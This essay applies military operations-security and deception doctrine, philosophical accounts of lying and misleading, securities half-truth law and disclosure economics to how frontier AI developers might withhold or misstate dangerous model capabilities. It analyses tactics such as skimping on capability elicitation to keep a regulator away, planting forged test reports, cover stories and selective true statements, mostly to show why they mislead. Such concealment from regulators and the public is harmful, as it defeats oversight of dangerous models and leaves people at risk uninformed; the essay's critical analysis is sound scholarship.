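# Concealment and misdirection in what AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities

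## Operations security, deception and what AI developers know

Armed forces can hide true information from an opponent, which is called operations security, or plant false information, which is called military deception. Each has its own planners and rules in military doctrine, the official guidance commanders work from. Companies that build advanced AI face a similar choice when they learn something alarming about one of their models. The military distinction is one way to think about what they may withhold and what they may not misstate.

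Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as finding serious software flaws or helping to make weapons. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. On release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

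Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can reliably break into a widely used kind of server software with little human help, and nobody outside the company knows. Rival developers would like to know, because learning that a result is possible is often the best hint for reproducing it. Regulators want to know whether to step in before release. The public also has a stake, including the hospitals and town councils that run the software and could be patching it. Any announcement would reach all of these groups at once, along with anyone thinking of stealing the model.

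### What operations security protects

The main American text on operations security is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (Joint Publication 3-13.3, 2016), which defines two main terms. Critical information is the set of specific facts about one's own intentions, capabilities and activities that an adversary needs to plan and act effectively. An indicator is an observable action or public detail from which others can piece together what someone is hiding. Neither has to be classified, which distinguishes operations security from protecting classified material with safes and clearances. Operations security deals mostly with facts that look harmless individually but can do harm when combined.

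In one of the manual's examples, a distinctive piece of ground equipment known to be used to service strategic bombers appears at a fighter base. An analyst who spots it may conclude that bombers are there or on their way, and will look for other signs. The equipment stands out as a contrast, a departure from the usual profile of an activity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rate contrasts as the most reliable means of detection because an observer only has to recognise a change, not understand it.

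Operations security, by one definition, "denies information without misrepresenting it", whereas cover hides an identity or affiliation by asserting something false about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish operations security from deception by method. Both can lead an adversary to a wrong decision, but operations security does so by concealing important information and deception by circulating misleading information. A developer that keeps quiet about its model may therefore leave a rival just as badly mistaken as one that lies about it.

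Operations security and deception even overlap in method. The same manual lists deception among the countermeasures available to operations security, alongside encryption, concealment and direct strikes on the enemy's intelligence system. This overlap is called deception in support of operations security, and it creates false indicators to protect a secret without targeting a particular decision maker. To limit it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give operations security planners no authority to conduct deception operations and require them to work through the command's deception officer.

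### The five steps on an unreleased model

The operations security process has five steps: identify critical information, analyse the threat, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risk and apply countermeasures. No published work appears to apply these steps to an AI developer, so doing so here extrapolates from a manual written with troop movements in mind. The model that can break into servers is a fair test case.

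To identify critical information, planners start from the questions an adversary is likely to ask. The developer's list would include the unpatched flaws that the model has found, the prompts and tools that testers used to elicit the attacks, and the location of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. It is harder to decide whether the mere existence of the capability belongs on the list. Disclosing it could alert thieves that the weights are worth stealing, but it could also alert hospitals to hurry with their updates. The doctrine's criterion is whether an adversary needs the fact to act effectively. A company's failure to run a test it had promised would be embarrassing, but would seldom meet that criterion.

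To **analyse the threat**, the planner asks who the adversary is, what he wants, how he collects information and with whom he shares it. The developer's plausible adversaries are a foreign intelligence service seeking the weights, criminals seeking the flaws, and perhaps a competitor seeking the method. All of them can see job advertisements, conference talks and the social media accounts of staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ask what the adversary already knows, since it is too late to protect that information. Companies might easily forget this question. If university researchers have published the same attack technique, the developer gains nothing by hiding it.

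**Vulnerability analysis.** A vulnerability exists only where the adversary can collect an indicator, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. The developer's job advertisement for a specialist in software attacks fails this test because it is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since every large technology company hires such people. A sudden burst of flaw reports from the developer to the volunteers who maintain the server software would create a vulnerability. A competent attacker could guess within a day what had produced the reports, and could start hunting for similar flaws before the owners of the servers had installed a fix. Predictable routines also create vulnerabilities. The manual describes an air force that always grounds its aircraft for maintenance before a surge of flights, which allows an observer to predict the surge. A developer that always calls in outside testers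 six weeks before a launch reveals its launch dates in the same way.

To assess risk, the planner compares the harm a countermeasure would do to the mission with the harm the adversary could do by exploiting the vulnerability. If the countermeasure would do more harm, the planner should leave the vulnerability in place, but only with the commander's approval. A countermeasure can also reveal what it is meant to protect, as when a force camouflages buildings that it had always left in plain view. The developer could send its flaw reports through a neutral clearing house that passes them on without naming the finder. That would still be operations security, provided the clearing house asserted nothing false about where the reports came from. The developer could also stop sending the reports, which would remove the indicator but leave the hospitals exposed.

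The manual's method for weighing options is poorly suited to that last one. It counts time, resources, personnel and interference with one's own operations, but has no separate category for harm to outsiders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff come closest to addressing such harm in a passage on websites, where they mention the hazards of storage sites and say that civil defence must be balanced against giving an adversary targeting data. People who live beside an ammunition dump have a claim to know about it, even though the enemy would also like to know. Most of what a developer has to decide about a dangerous capability involves the same balance between warning people at risk and informing an adversary.

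**Apply countermeasures.** The command carries out its chosen measures and watches how the adversary reacts. One suggested sign of success is a drop in attempts to trick staff into giving information away, which a developer's security team could also count. The plan must also provide for ending the measures. A military force does this so that future adversaries cannot learn how it hid things. A developer would have a better reason, because flaws in its servers no longer need to be kept secret once they are patched. Without an end date, a delay in disclosing them would become permanent.

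The five steps of operations security are easy to apply to an AI developer, which is a warning sign. The threat analysis defines an adversary as anyone with the intent and capability to act against the planned operation. A regulator that might delay a launch fits that definition quite well. A planner could name the regulator as the adversary and complete the remaining steps, because none of the five steps tests whether someone should be treated as an adversary.

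### How military deception works

The corresponding text for deception is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), Joint Publication 3-13.4. It defines military deception as deliberately misleading an adversary's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, to one's own advantage. The commander first decides what the enemy should do, such as defend the wrong sector. Planners then choose the target, the person with the authority to order that action, and work out what that person would have to believe to order it.

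The belief takes the form of a story, which ideally reads like the target's own intelligence estimate. It has to be believable, consistent with what the target knows of the deceiver's habits, and within the deceiver's apparent means. A good deceiver also expects the target to check the story and makes sure several sources support it. The story usually reaches the target through conduits, such as foreign intelligence services, reconnaissance systems and open sources, each of which may filter or distort it.

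The planning method is called "see, think, do". Planners ask what the target will see, what he will conclude from it, and what he will then do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate it with Operation Bodyguard, the deception that protected the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies flew air raids, broadcast false communications and invented an army. The German high command saw all this, concluded that the invasion would come at the Pas de Calais, and reinforced that area with a field army. By this standard, the deception succeeded because the Germans sent reinforcements, and it would have failed if they had believed it but moved no troops.

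The same manual describes a smaller deception that relied on ordinary evidence. Before the battle of El Alamein, British camouflage crews laid out empty petrol tins to look like a water pipeline under slow construction. German observers worked out a completion date that fell ten days after the real attack. Rommel, their commander, was away when the battle began.

A regulator could be misled as the German high command was. Suppose it reads a system card that reports poor scores on hacking tests, concludes that the model falls below the level of concern, and opens no inquiry. If the developer skimped on elicitation to keep the regulator away, its conduct would fit the definition of military deception, which covers causing inaction as well as action, except that the regulator is not an adversary.

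In another respect, the military definition of deception is narrower than the everyday idea of lying. It excludes false statements that a developer makes to the public with no particular decision maker or act in mind. Showing that a developer had not carried out a military deception would therefore be a weak defence, because it could still have told the public something false.

The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) places hiding and lying on a single four-level scale, and planners coordinate the levels to control what an enemy perceives. The scale applies fairly directly to AI developers.

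| Level | In the Army's scheme | A developer's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Facts and actions visible to all | The system card reports the hacking result |
| Denial | Critical information and indicators under protection | The card reports the result but not how testers got it |
| Misdirection | False indicators and other activity meant to confuse | The company floats several conflicting launch dates |
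| Deceit | False information delivered under an approved deception plan | The card reports that the model cannot hack, so that a regulator will not act |

In the Army, every commander routinely protects critical information, but a plan to create false indicators needs approval from two levels higher up, even when its only purpose is to support operations security. A company may have no such checkpoint between leaving something out of a document and making something up, and the same few people may well do both.

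### Whom doctrine lets a force mislead

The definition already restricts deception to military, paramilitary or violent extremist adversaries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that information a commander makes public must not be part of any deception, because the force would lose the public's trust. Deception activities, including planning, may not target, mislead or try to influence the US Congress, public or news media. Misinforming reporters about military capabilities in ways that sway American decision makers or public opinion violates Defense Department policy.

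The U.S. Army repeats the ban and extends it to the US Government as a whole. Yet its manual also adopts the joint publication's definition of conduits, which includes "foreign and domestic news media" among the pathways to an enemy decision maker. The two passages are partly compatible, since a newspaper may report tanks it really saw moving, and an enemy may draw the wrong conclusion without any officer having lied to a journalist. But the newspaper's own readers will draw that conclusion too. The Army uses legal review to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the chance of such influence. In practice, this forbids targeting the home public but treats incidental influence on it as something to reduce.

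The law of war forbids some lies even against an enemy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to rely on a protection that the law of war grants, with the intent to betray that reliance. Examples include feigning surrender to lure soldiers into a trap and carrying armed combatants to an attack in an ambulance marked with a red cross. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that such acts endanger civilians by undermining the law of war. Troops who have taken fire from one ambulance will be less willing to spare the next one. Ruses are lawful, and the U.S. Army counts dummy guns, fake radio messages and planted false information among them. It does not permit lying that involves "a breach of faith or a moral obligation to speak the truth".

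That wording is easier to apply outside the military than the rest of the doctrine, because it depends on what the listener is entitled to expect and doesn't mention weapons. A civilian counterpart of perfidy would be abusing a channel that works only because people trust it. For example, if a developer put a false statement in a security warning to mislead a competitor's engineers, maintainers would have reason to doubt the next warning too.

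A revised edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* has replaced the 2012 text. *Military deception*, a 2019 post from the Federation of American Scientists, dated the revision to 2017 and described it as restricted in distribution, but a scanned copy is now public. The revision keeps the old definition of military deception and the rule about public information, adds a fuller analysis of prohibited deceptions, and makes explicit that the target may be a military "or other valid" decision maker. Both publications belong to what the Pentagon used to call information operations. Joint doctrine has replaced that label with "operations in the information environment", according to a 2024 note in *Information Capabilities*, a military reference page from The Lightning Press.

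Newer definitions of deception have tended to drop the requirement of an adversary. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024), a Military.com article, quotes the Marines' definition as "a deliberate distortion of reality imposed on another" from which the deceiver gains an advantage. A company that misleads its regulator meets this definition but not the joint one, which requires an adversary. Anyone who borrows the term therefore has to specify which definition they mean.

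NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020), which Britain reissued in 2023, covers both subjects in one volume. Its five steps for operations security differ from the American ones. It combines threat, vulnerability and risk in a single assessment, then adds two later steps for monitoring whether the measures work and for consulting the rest of the staff throughout, including whoever releases information to the public. It also describes operations security more loosely, allowing "passive or active means" and including manipulation of an adversary's understanding as well as denial of access. It therefore has no real equivalent to the American phrase about not misrepresenting anything.

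NATO draws a less clear line between the two activities and, perhaps for that reason, warns more explicitly against blurring it. It tells planners not to conflate them "in a manner that would erode legal and policy restraints placed on deception", and it gives public affairs staff no role in planning or executing deception. Allies still disagree about the outer limits of deception. NATO's text treats capturing an enemy by perfidy as unlawful, but the United States entered a reservation saying it does not read the law that way.

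### Three audiences and no enemy

A developer with a dangerous model speaks to rivals, regulators and the public, none of whom is a wartime enemy. Its real adversaries are the intelligence services and criminals who would steal the model's weights or exploit its flaws, and they overhear what the company tells everyone else.

Under the Army's rule, the force may not mislead Congress or the rest of the US Government. A regulator has roughly the same role as an overseer of AI developers, so the doctrine offers no support for deceiving it. Disclosure law determines what a developer may leave unsaid.

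The armed forces must not lie to the American public, and they must also keep it informed. *DoD Stresses Importance of Public Affairs* (Aftergood, 2015) quotes a Defense Department publication that sets out this duty to inform, which also covers the forces' own members. AI developers sell their models across borders and cannot easily separate a domestic public from a foreign one, but it is not clear that the distinction would help them if they could. American forces do run campaigns to influence foreign audiences, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that these generally stick to the truth, and attribute this to the need to stay credible for the next campaign, expressly not to law or policy. A company that publishes a system card with every model also needs to stay credible for the next one.

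Military deception manuals do not justify lying to a rival company, even though rivals are the closest thing an AI developer has to an adversary and the temptation to borrow the whole doctrine is strongest with them. An army's freedom to trick its opponent comes with the law of armed conflict, which permits ruses but forbids perfidy. NATO points out that this law does not apply below the threshold of armed conflict, where other legal or policy limits may. Competition between companies is always below that threshold. A developer doesn't need the law of war to hide a training method from a competitor, since firms routinely keep trade secrets, but lying to a competitor would need a separate justification.

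A developer also faces a practical obstacle to deceiving only its rivals, because it discloses mainly through a public document, the system card. An army can feed false radio traffic to enemy listeners and brief a congressional committee truthfully in private. A developer can leave a detail out of the card and give it to a regulator in confidence, but a falsehood meant for rivals would also reach the regulator and any hospital using the card to decide whether to patch its servers immediately.

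## Decoys, cover stories and true statements that mislead

Besides staying silent or lying outright, a developer that wants to hide a dangerous capability can plant a decoy for spies to find, give a cover story for something outsiders have noticed, or answer a question with a true but misleading statement. Military planners have rules for decoys and cover stories, but philosophers and judges are better guides to true statements that mislead.

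### False clues that protect a secret

Deception in support of operations security, which protects a secret with false indicators, can be quite simple. In their 2012 manual on deception, the Joint Chiefs of Staff mention false markings that disguise which aircraft or vehicles have moved, and cover stories that give a plausible explanation for an activity that can't be hidden. A developer whose security staff suddenly start working nights could say it is moving offices.

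The revised edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, helps explain why planners group these tricks with secrecy. It treats an adversary's decisions as a loop in which he observes, orients himself, decides and acts. Operations security breaks the loop early by leaving him too little reliable information to assess. Military deception requires him to complete the loop using false information, because the deceiver wants him to take a particular action. False clues that merely confuse him also break the loop early, and a diagram in the manual puts them on the side headed "Protect the Real".

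American doctrine classifies concealment by method and by purpose, and the two criteria give conflicting answers. A decoy is deception by method, because it shows others something false, but operations security by purpose, because it protects a secret. Camouflage also fits both categories. The 2012 edition gives the aim of camouflage as "confusing, misleading, or evading the adversary", and the revision classifies it as an operations security measure.

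In the armed forces, the label affects what a commander may do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a policy under which commanders may plant false clues to support operations security during normal operations, but may use other military deception only when their forces are fighting or facing imminent attack. A company that judged by purpose would give itself the same peacetime permission, and that permission would be very broad because a flat denial also protects a secret. To distinguish a denial from silence, the company would have to judge by method.

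Cover hides someone's identity by asserting something false. It needs its own approved plan, whether it supports operations security or deception. Suppose a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to find flaws in server software, then report them under the name of an invented consultancy. The reports describe each flaw accurately but mislead the volunteers who maintain the software about where they came from. The volunteers can fix the flaws, but they have no way of knowing that hundreds more reports may follow.

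The easiest decoy to justify is one that only a thief will see. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest luring intruders to bait systems called "honey pots" and building false servers. A developer could label a file of useless numbers as its new model's weights and store it on a server that no employee has reason to open. Nobody to whom the company owes an honest answer would read it. A forged test report in a public code repository might protect the same secret, but a hospital or a regulator could find it as easily as a spy.

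### When hiding counts as deception

In *Cheating and Deception*, the historian J. Bowyer Bell and the deception scholar Barton Whaley (1991) divide deception into hiding the truth and showing the false. They argue that both are always present, so hiding is not a separate activity from deceiving. A conjuror who hides a coin in one hand, for example, also has to show a hand that appears empty. When Bell and Whaley worked out this scheme in 1979, they found that hardly anyone except stage magicians had examined what deception is.

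Whaley named six tricks. Masking makes the real thing invisible, repackaging disguises it, and dazzling confuses anyone who looks at it. Mimicking copies something else, inventing makes up something new, and decoying draws attention elsewhere. A developer would be masking its hacking results if it left them out of a system card and let the card look complete. It would be repackaging if it described the hacking tests as routine checks of code quality, and decoying if it published a long chapter of warnings about chemistry, hoping nobody would ask about software.

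Masking can work through a true statement. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, gives the example of a headline reporting that former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder had called Russia's annexation of Crimea legitimate. The headline left out his posts at Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-controlled energy companies, leaving the reader to think that a disinterested elder statesman had spoken. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) similarly counts withholding information as a kind of deception and notes that people can deceive without explicitly lying.

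A definition this broad needs a limit, or it would count all secrecy as deception. Intent can supply one. If deception means manipulating appearances to convey a false reality, as the National Academies put it, then a company that openly refuses to discuss its results is hiding something but not deceiving anyone, because it has not tried to disguise the omission.

A rival account comes from a report for the Central Intelligence Agency. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". They picture it as three nested ideas, with secret-keeping at the centre, lying around it and deception outermost. A liar keeps a secret and also pushes the victim away from the truth. To deceive, he must in addition be believed, so a liar whose story fails has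 still lied but has deceived nobody. On this account secrecy is an ingredient of every deception, but keeping a secret does not amount to deceiving. (They call the innermost idea "cover", the reverse of the 2016 manual's usage, in which cover always involves a falsehood.)

The same study distinguishes two effects of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so that he delays or spreads his forces thinly. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone the imaginary landings. Later German testimony suggests that the Germans were confused about both the place and the date. Misleading deception instead makes one wrong answer attractive. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain, and encouraged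 Stalin to expect an ultimatum before any attack. Whaley writes that this expectation left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

Daniel and colleagues treat misleading a target and confusing it as ends of a continuum. Deceptions planned to mislead tend to move towards confusion when the target delays choosing, and few commanders commit entirely to one possibility. Daniel and colleagues estimate that even the deception about the Normandy landings got only about three-quarters of the way to complete misdirection, because German forces still covered other stretches of the coast.

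The U.S. Army advises that misleading an enemy takes more detailed knowledge of how it gathers intelligence and makes decisions than confusing it does, and that ambiguity works best on commanders who are already indecisive. Confusion can also harm the public, even if a developer considers it milder because it pushes nobody towards a particular falsehood. If a company scattered contradictory hints about which software its model could attack, a hospital would face the same problem as the German generals, with fewer staff to divide among the possible targets. It might check every system superficially, or wait for better information before checking any. Such a delay, which is what a deceiver wants from an enemy, would give the hospital's attackers more time.

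### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers usually define lying more narrowly than deceiving. In the traditional definition that James Edwin Mahon sets out in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2015), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. It is still a lie if the other person doesn't believe it. Deceiving doesn't require a statement, but somebody must end up with a false belief, so a forged test report that nobody opens hasn't deceived anyone.

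Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception more broadly in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977). On their account, a deceiver may cause someone to acquire a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or fail to acquire a true one. A deceiver may also allow any of these to happen, which makes eight forms of deception, four by commission and four by omission. Taken literally, this means that a developer deceives a hospital whenever it stays silent so that the hospital won't learn what the developer's model can do.

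Mahon, in *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), rejects that result. He argues that someone who merely lacks a true belief is ignorant, and that deceiving him requires leaving him with a false one. His objection seems right, but it only partly clears a silent developer, because many of the developer's readers already have false beliefs. Hospital technicians who have never thought about AI and software flaws are ignorant, but those who read last year's system card and concluded that the company's models cannot find serious flaws are now mistaken, and a little encouragement will keep them so. The U.S. Army teaches that it is generally easier to help a target keep a belief than to change it. It calls this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who exploited his opponent's existing belief that he faced a larger army.

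Sissela Bok applies different burdens of proof to lying and secrecy. In *Lying* (1978), she starts from a presumption against lies, so anyone who tells one must justify it. In *Secrets* (1982), she defines secrecy as intentional concealment and applies no such presumption to it in general, since people need some control over what others know about them. This distinction is close to the military one between operations security and deception. But Bok is much more suspicious of secrecy when the people who practise it hold power over others, because it shields them from criticism and correction. A company that knows how to break into a hospital's servers has that kind of power over the hospital, whether or not it intends to use it.

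Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), holds that a person lies only by saying something he believes to be false in a setting where he vouches for its truth. Someone who says only true things can therefore mislead without lying. Saul argues that this difference, which people often take great trouble to preserve, usually has no moral weight. In one of her cases, a cook who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy has used peanut oil in the meal. When the guest asks whether the food is safe for her, he truthfully answers that he did not put any peanuts in it. It is hard to believe that he has behaved any better than if he had lied.

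The cook who misleads and the cook who lies both deliberately give the guest the same false belief, and both expect the guest to die as a result. The misleading cook avoids saying anything false, but that doesn't make the guest any safer. Saul therefore denies that misleading is generally better than lying, though she allows exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms and accepts that a person's choice to mislead may sometimes reveal something about their character.

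The common reply that the hearer of a misleading truth shares the responsibility, because she drew the false conclusion herself, seems weak. People have to rely on ordinary inferences when they talk to each other, and a speaker who exploits one on purpose can hardly blame the hearer for making it, even if she could have been more careful.

Jonathan Webber makes a stronger reply in *Liar!* (2013). Someone caught misleading loses credibility for what he implies, but hearers can still rely on what he asserts, whereas a liar loses credibility for both. Hearers who have been misled by a true statement can still get at the facts by asking a more exact question. If a developer has a record of never stating a falsehood, a regulator who receives an evasive answer can narrow the question until the company must either tell the truth or refuse to reply.

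American perjury law depends on the same idea. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account for years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was true and the remedy for an evasive answer is for the lawyer to ask a further question.

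Webber's reply therefore works best where someone can ask that question. A regulator with the power to demand answers can ask it, and a reporter can try, but the technician reading a system card at a hospital cannot. She has only the published sentence, so a misleading truth deceives her just as a lie would. The distinction between lying and misleading is worth keeping in a hearing, but it gives a developer very little excuse in a public document.

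### The half-truth rule

Investors are in much the same position as the technician, since few of them can question a company about its prospectus, and US securities law therefore restricts true statements that mislead. Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule on fraudulent statements about securities, forbids making untrue statements of material fact and leaving out a material fact when the omission makes other statements misleading. In 2024 the Supreme Court had to decide whether the rule also covers a company that says nothing at all about something it had a duty to report.

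The case was *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*. A Macquarie subsidiary ran storage tanks for heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil and other products. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit, to apply from 2020, that would shut most such oil out of the market for ships' fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because of the decline in that oil, and its share price fell by about 41 per cent. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to report known trends likely to affect its business, and that its failure to do so broke Rule 10b-5(b).

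The Court ruled unanimously for Macquarie. Justice Sotomayor's opinion distinguishes pure omissions from half-truths. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. Sotomayor compares a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even when the speaker had a duty to disclose the information.

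The Court held only that breaching a duty to speak is not by itself a misleading statement. It did not free companies from their duties to disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce the reporting regulation, and another statute makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statements they file when offering securities. The same distinction is useful for judging AI developers. A company that stays silent when a law or contract requires it to report has done something wrong, and we can say so without calling the silence deception.

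The rule protects only a few of the people whom a developer might mislead. It covers statements in connection with buying or selling securities, so it does not help a hospital that relied on a system card. An investor who sues must also prove, among other things, that the company knew or recklessly ignored that it was misleading people, and that the investor lost money as a result. The principle behind the rule does not depend on money, however. Someone who chooses to speak on a subject takes on a duty to add whatever the hearer needs in order not to be misled. Military doctrine has no such principle. It forbids using operations security to misrepresent information, but leaves open whether a selection of true facts can be a misrepresentation.

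### Five answers to one question

Suppose a developer's unreleased model can find serious software flaws, and a reporter asks the developer whether it can. In the first round of testing, the model had no software tools and found nothing important. In the second round, testers supplied the tools, and the model repeatedly broke into a common kind of server.

The company could give any of five responses:

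- **No comment.** A spokesman says that the company does not discuss unreleased models.
- **A marked redaction.** The company publishes its test report with a passage blacked out. A note says that the passage gives a result on software flaws, and that publishing it would help attackers.
- **A true but selective sentence.** "In our first round of testing, the model found no serious flaws."
- **A planted false clue.** The company does not reply, but leaves a forged sheet of poor test scores in a public code repository, where the reporter is likely to find it.
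- **A flat denial.** "No, it can't."

The table shows which of these count as deception under five of the schemes, leaving aside the military requirement that the target be an adversary. The last column assumes that investors are relying on the answer.

| Response | Joint doctrine, judged by method | Whaley | Daniel and Herbig | Mahon | Rule 10b-5(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | No | Only if meant to create a false picture | No | No | No, a pure omission |
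| Marked redaction | No | No | No | No | No, if the note is accurate |
| Selective sentence | Unclear | Yes, masking | Yes, if believed | Yes, if believed | Yes, a half-truth |
| Planted false clue | Yes | Yes, inventing | Yes, if believed | Yes, if believed | Yes, an untrue statement |
| Flat denial | Yes | Yes, inventing | Yes, if believed | Yes, if believed | Yes, an untrue statement |

Chisholm and Feehan's definition, read literally, covers all five cases, even the marked redaction, because the black bar stops the reader from learning something true. That is a good reason to prefer a narrower definition. Saul would call the flat denial a lie and the selective sentence misleading. The forged sheet is a lie if the company presents the scores as its own. For Bok, the refusal to comment and the redaction are secrecy, and the other three are attempts to deceive.

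The forged sheet also shows why judging deception by its purpose is dangerous. Its makers might describe it as deception in support of operations security, since it protects the second-round result and isn't aimed at any particular decision maker. But the reporter's readers would be worse off whether one forged sheet pointed them towards a single wrong answer or three contradictory ones left them confused.

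The selective sentence is hard to classify under military doctrine, because every word of it is true and a planner could say that the company merely withheld critical information from the reporter. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise deception planners to use a very high ratio of true indicators to false ones, because a story made mostly of facts survives checking. If a deception can consist almost entirely of true parts, the truth of each part cannot show that the whole is honest. The selective sentence therefore belongs with the denial, since both are meant to make the reporter believe that the model is harmless. The selective sentence may even be more convincing, because a sceptical reporter who asked to see the first-round results would find that they matched it.

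A marked redaction is still dishonest if its label is misleading. If a company said it had removed a passage to protect a trade secret, but really removed it because the result would alarm regulators, the stated reason would be a cover story. The text around the redaction can mislead too. If a report printed the first-round result in full and blacked out the second round under the words "technical details removed", most readers would think they had seen the answer and missed only the method.

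The company could fix the selective sentence by adding a few words: "In our first round of testing, the model found no serious flaws, and we are not publishing the results of later rounds." The later results would still be secret, although a good reporter would have a fair idea of what they were.

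## What others infer when a developer says nothing

A reporter who hears that a developer is withholding its later test results will probably suspect they are bad, because good results would have helped the company. Economists who study disclosure have shown that, under strict assumptions, she can reasonably infer the worst possible result. Those assumptions only partly hold for AI developers, and a company's chance of keeping a secret depends largely on which of them fail.

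### Why silence can look like the worst case

Suppose a seller knows something that buyers want to know, and buyers are aware that he knows it. He can prove it at no cost or keep quiet, but he cannot lie. Silence stops benefiting the sellers with the best news first, and then everyone else in turn. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981.

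Suppose testers give every new AI model a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer wants its model to look safe, and can either publish the score with proof or say nothing. If outsiders learned nothing from silence, they would assume that a silent developer's model scored 50, the average. Every developer whose model scored below 50 would then do better by publishing. The remaining silent scores would lie between 50 and 100, with an average of 75. Developers whose models scored between 50 and 75 would now look worse than they are, so they would publish too. Outsiders would then assume that a silent developer's model scored 87.5, then about 94, and so on up to 100.

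A developer with a score of 90 publishes it, because otherwise others would assume the score was 100. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe this as the standard result, in which people have to disclose mediocre and even bad news to avoid seeming to have worse. This happens without a law requiring disclosure, as long as the audience is sceptical enough.

Unravelling stops early if publishing itself harms the developer. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* traces this variation to a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia. A published score might harm an AI developer by showing thieves that its weights are worth stealing. Suppose this harm is as bad for the developer as looking 10 points more dangerous. Developers with scores above 80 then stay silent, and outsiders assume each of them scores 90, the average of that group. A developer at 85 prefers this to publishing, which would be as bad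 for it as looking like a 95. It has a respectable reason for staying silent, but its model is still among the most dangerous.

Silence is harder to interpret when audiences want different things. A high danger score may alarm a regulator but impress an investor, because it suggests a powerful model. If both assume the worst, the regulator will take silence as a sign of danger and the investor will take it as a sign of a weak model. Those with the best results also do not always publish them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Restaurants rated slightly lower did disclose, to stand out from worse ones. A developer with a strong reputation for safety might likewise feel no need to publish,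 so outsiders should be careful about assuming the worst of every silent company.

### Hiding among developers that never tested

Unravelling also requires everyone to know that the developer has a score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies managers who are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, even though releasing it would not damage the business. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers in a market who have sufficiently bad information "pool" with sellers who have none.

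The danger scores show how much cover this provides. Imagine 200 silent or potentially silent developers, 100 of which measured their scores and 100 of which never did. Call the cut-off above which a tested developer keeps quiet *t*. There are 100 − *t* developers hiding scores above it, with an average of (100 + *t*)/2, while the untested models average 50. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so *t* has to equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

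*t* = [100 × 50 + (100 − *t*) × (100 + *t*)/2] ÷ [100 + (100 − *t*)]

Tested developers publish scores below about 58.6 and withhold higher ones. Outsiders see about 141 silent developers and cannot tell which 41 of them are withholding a score and which were never tested. They therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 59, even if its actual score is 95.

More generally, if *q* is the chance that a developer never measured its score, the cut-off is 100 ÷ (1 + √*q*).

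| Chance that the developer never measured | Tested developers stay silent above | Share of tested developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51 | 49% |
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 10% | 76 | 24% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0% | 100 | None |

Even a 1 per cent chance that a company never ran the test is enough to let the most dangerous 9 per cent stay silent. Dye found a similar pattern in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which models investors who sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the firm withholds.

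A developer therefore has a reason to test in secret. If outsiders know that it tested, it has to publish whatever it finds, and they estimate its score at 50 on average. If they think there is an even chance that it didn't test, it can publish only scores below 59, and their estimate averages 41. This hurts companies that never tested, because outsiders estimate a silent company's score at 59. A developer that understood this might ask testers to report by phone instead of in writing, or call a hacking test a demonstration.

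A law requiring developers to publish every result would remove the advantage of secret testing, if they obeyed it. It would also remove much of the incentive to test, unless it required testing too, because testing costs money and a developer would appear to score 50 on average whether it tested or not. Not every company would obey. Dye (2013) assumes in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* that firms weigh the penalty for illegal silence against its benefits. With an even chance that a developer never measured its score, an expected penalty worth 10 points of apparent danger would raise the cut-off from 59 to only 68, so almost a third of developers that tested would still keep quiet.

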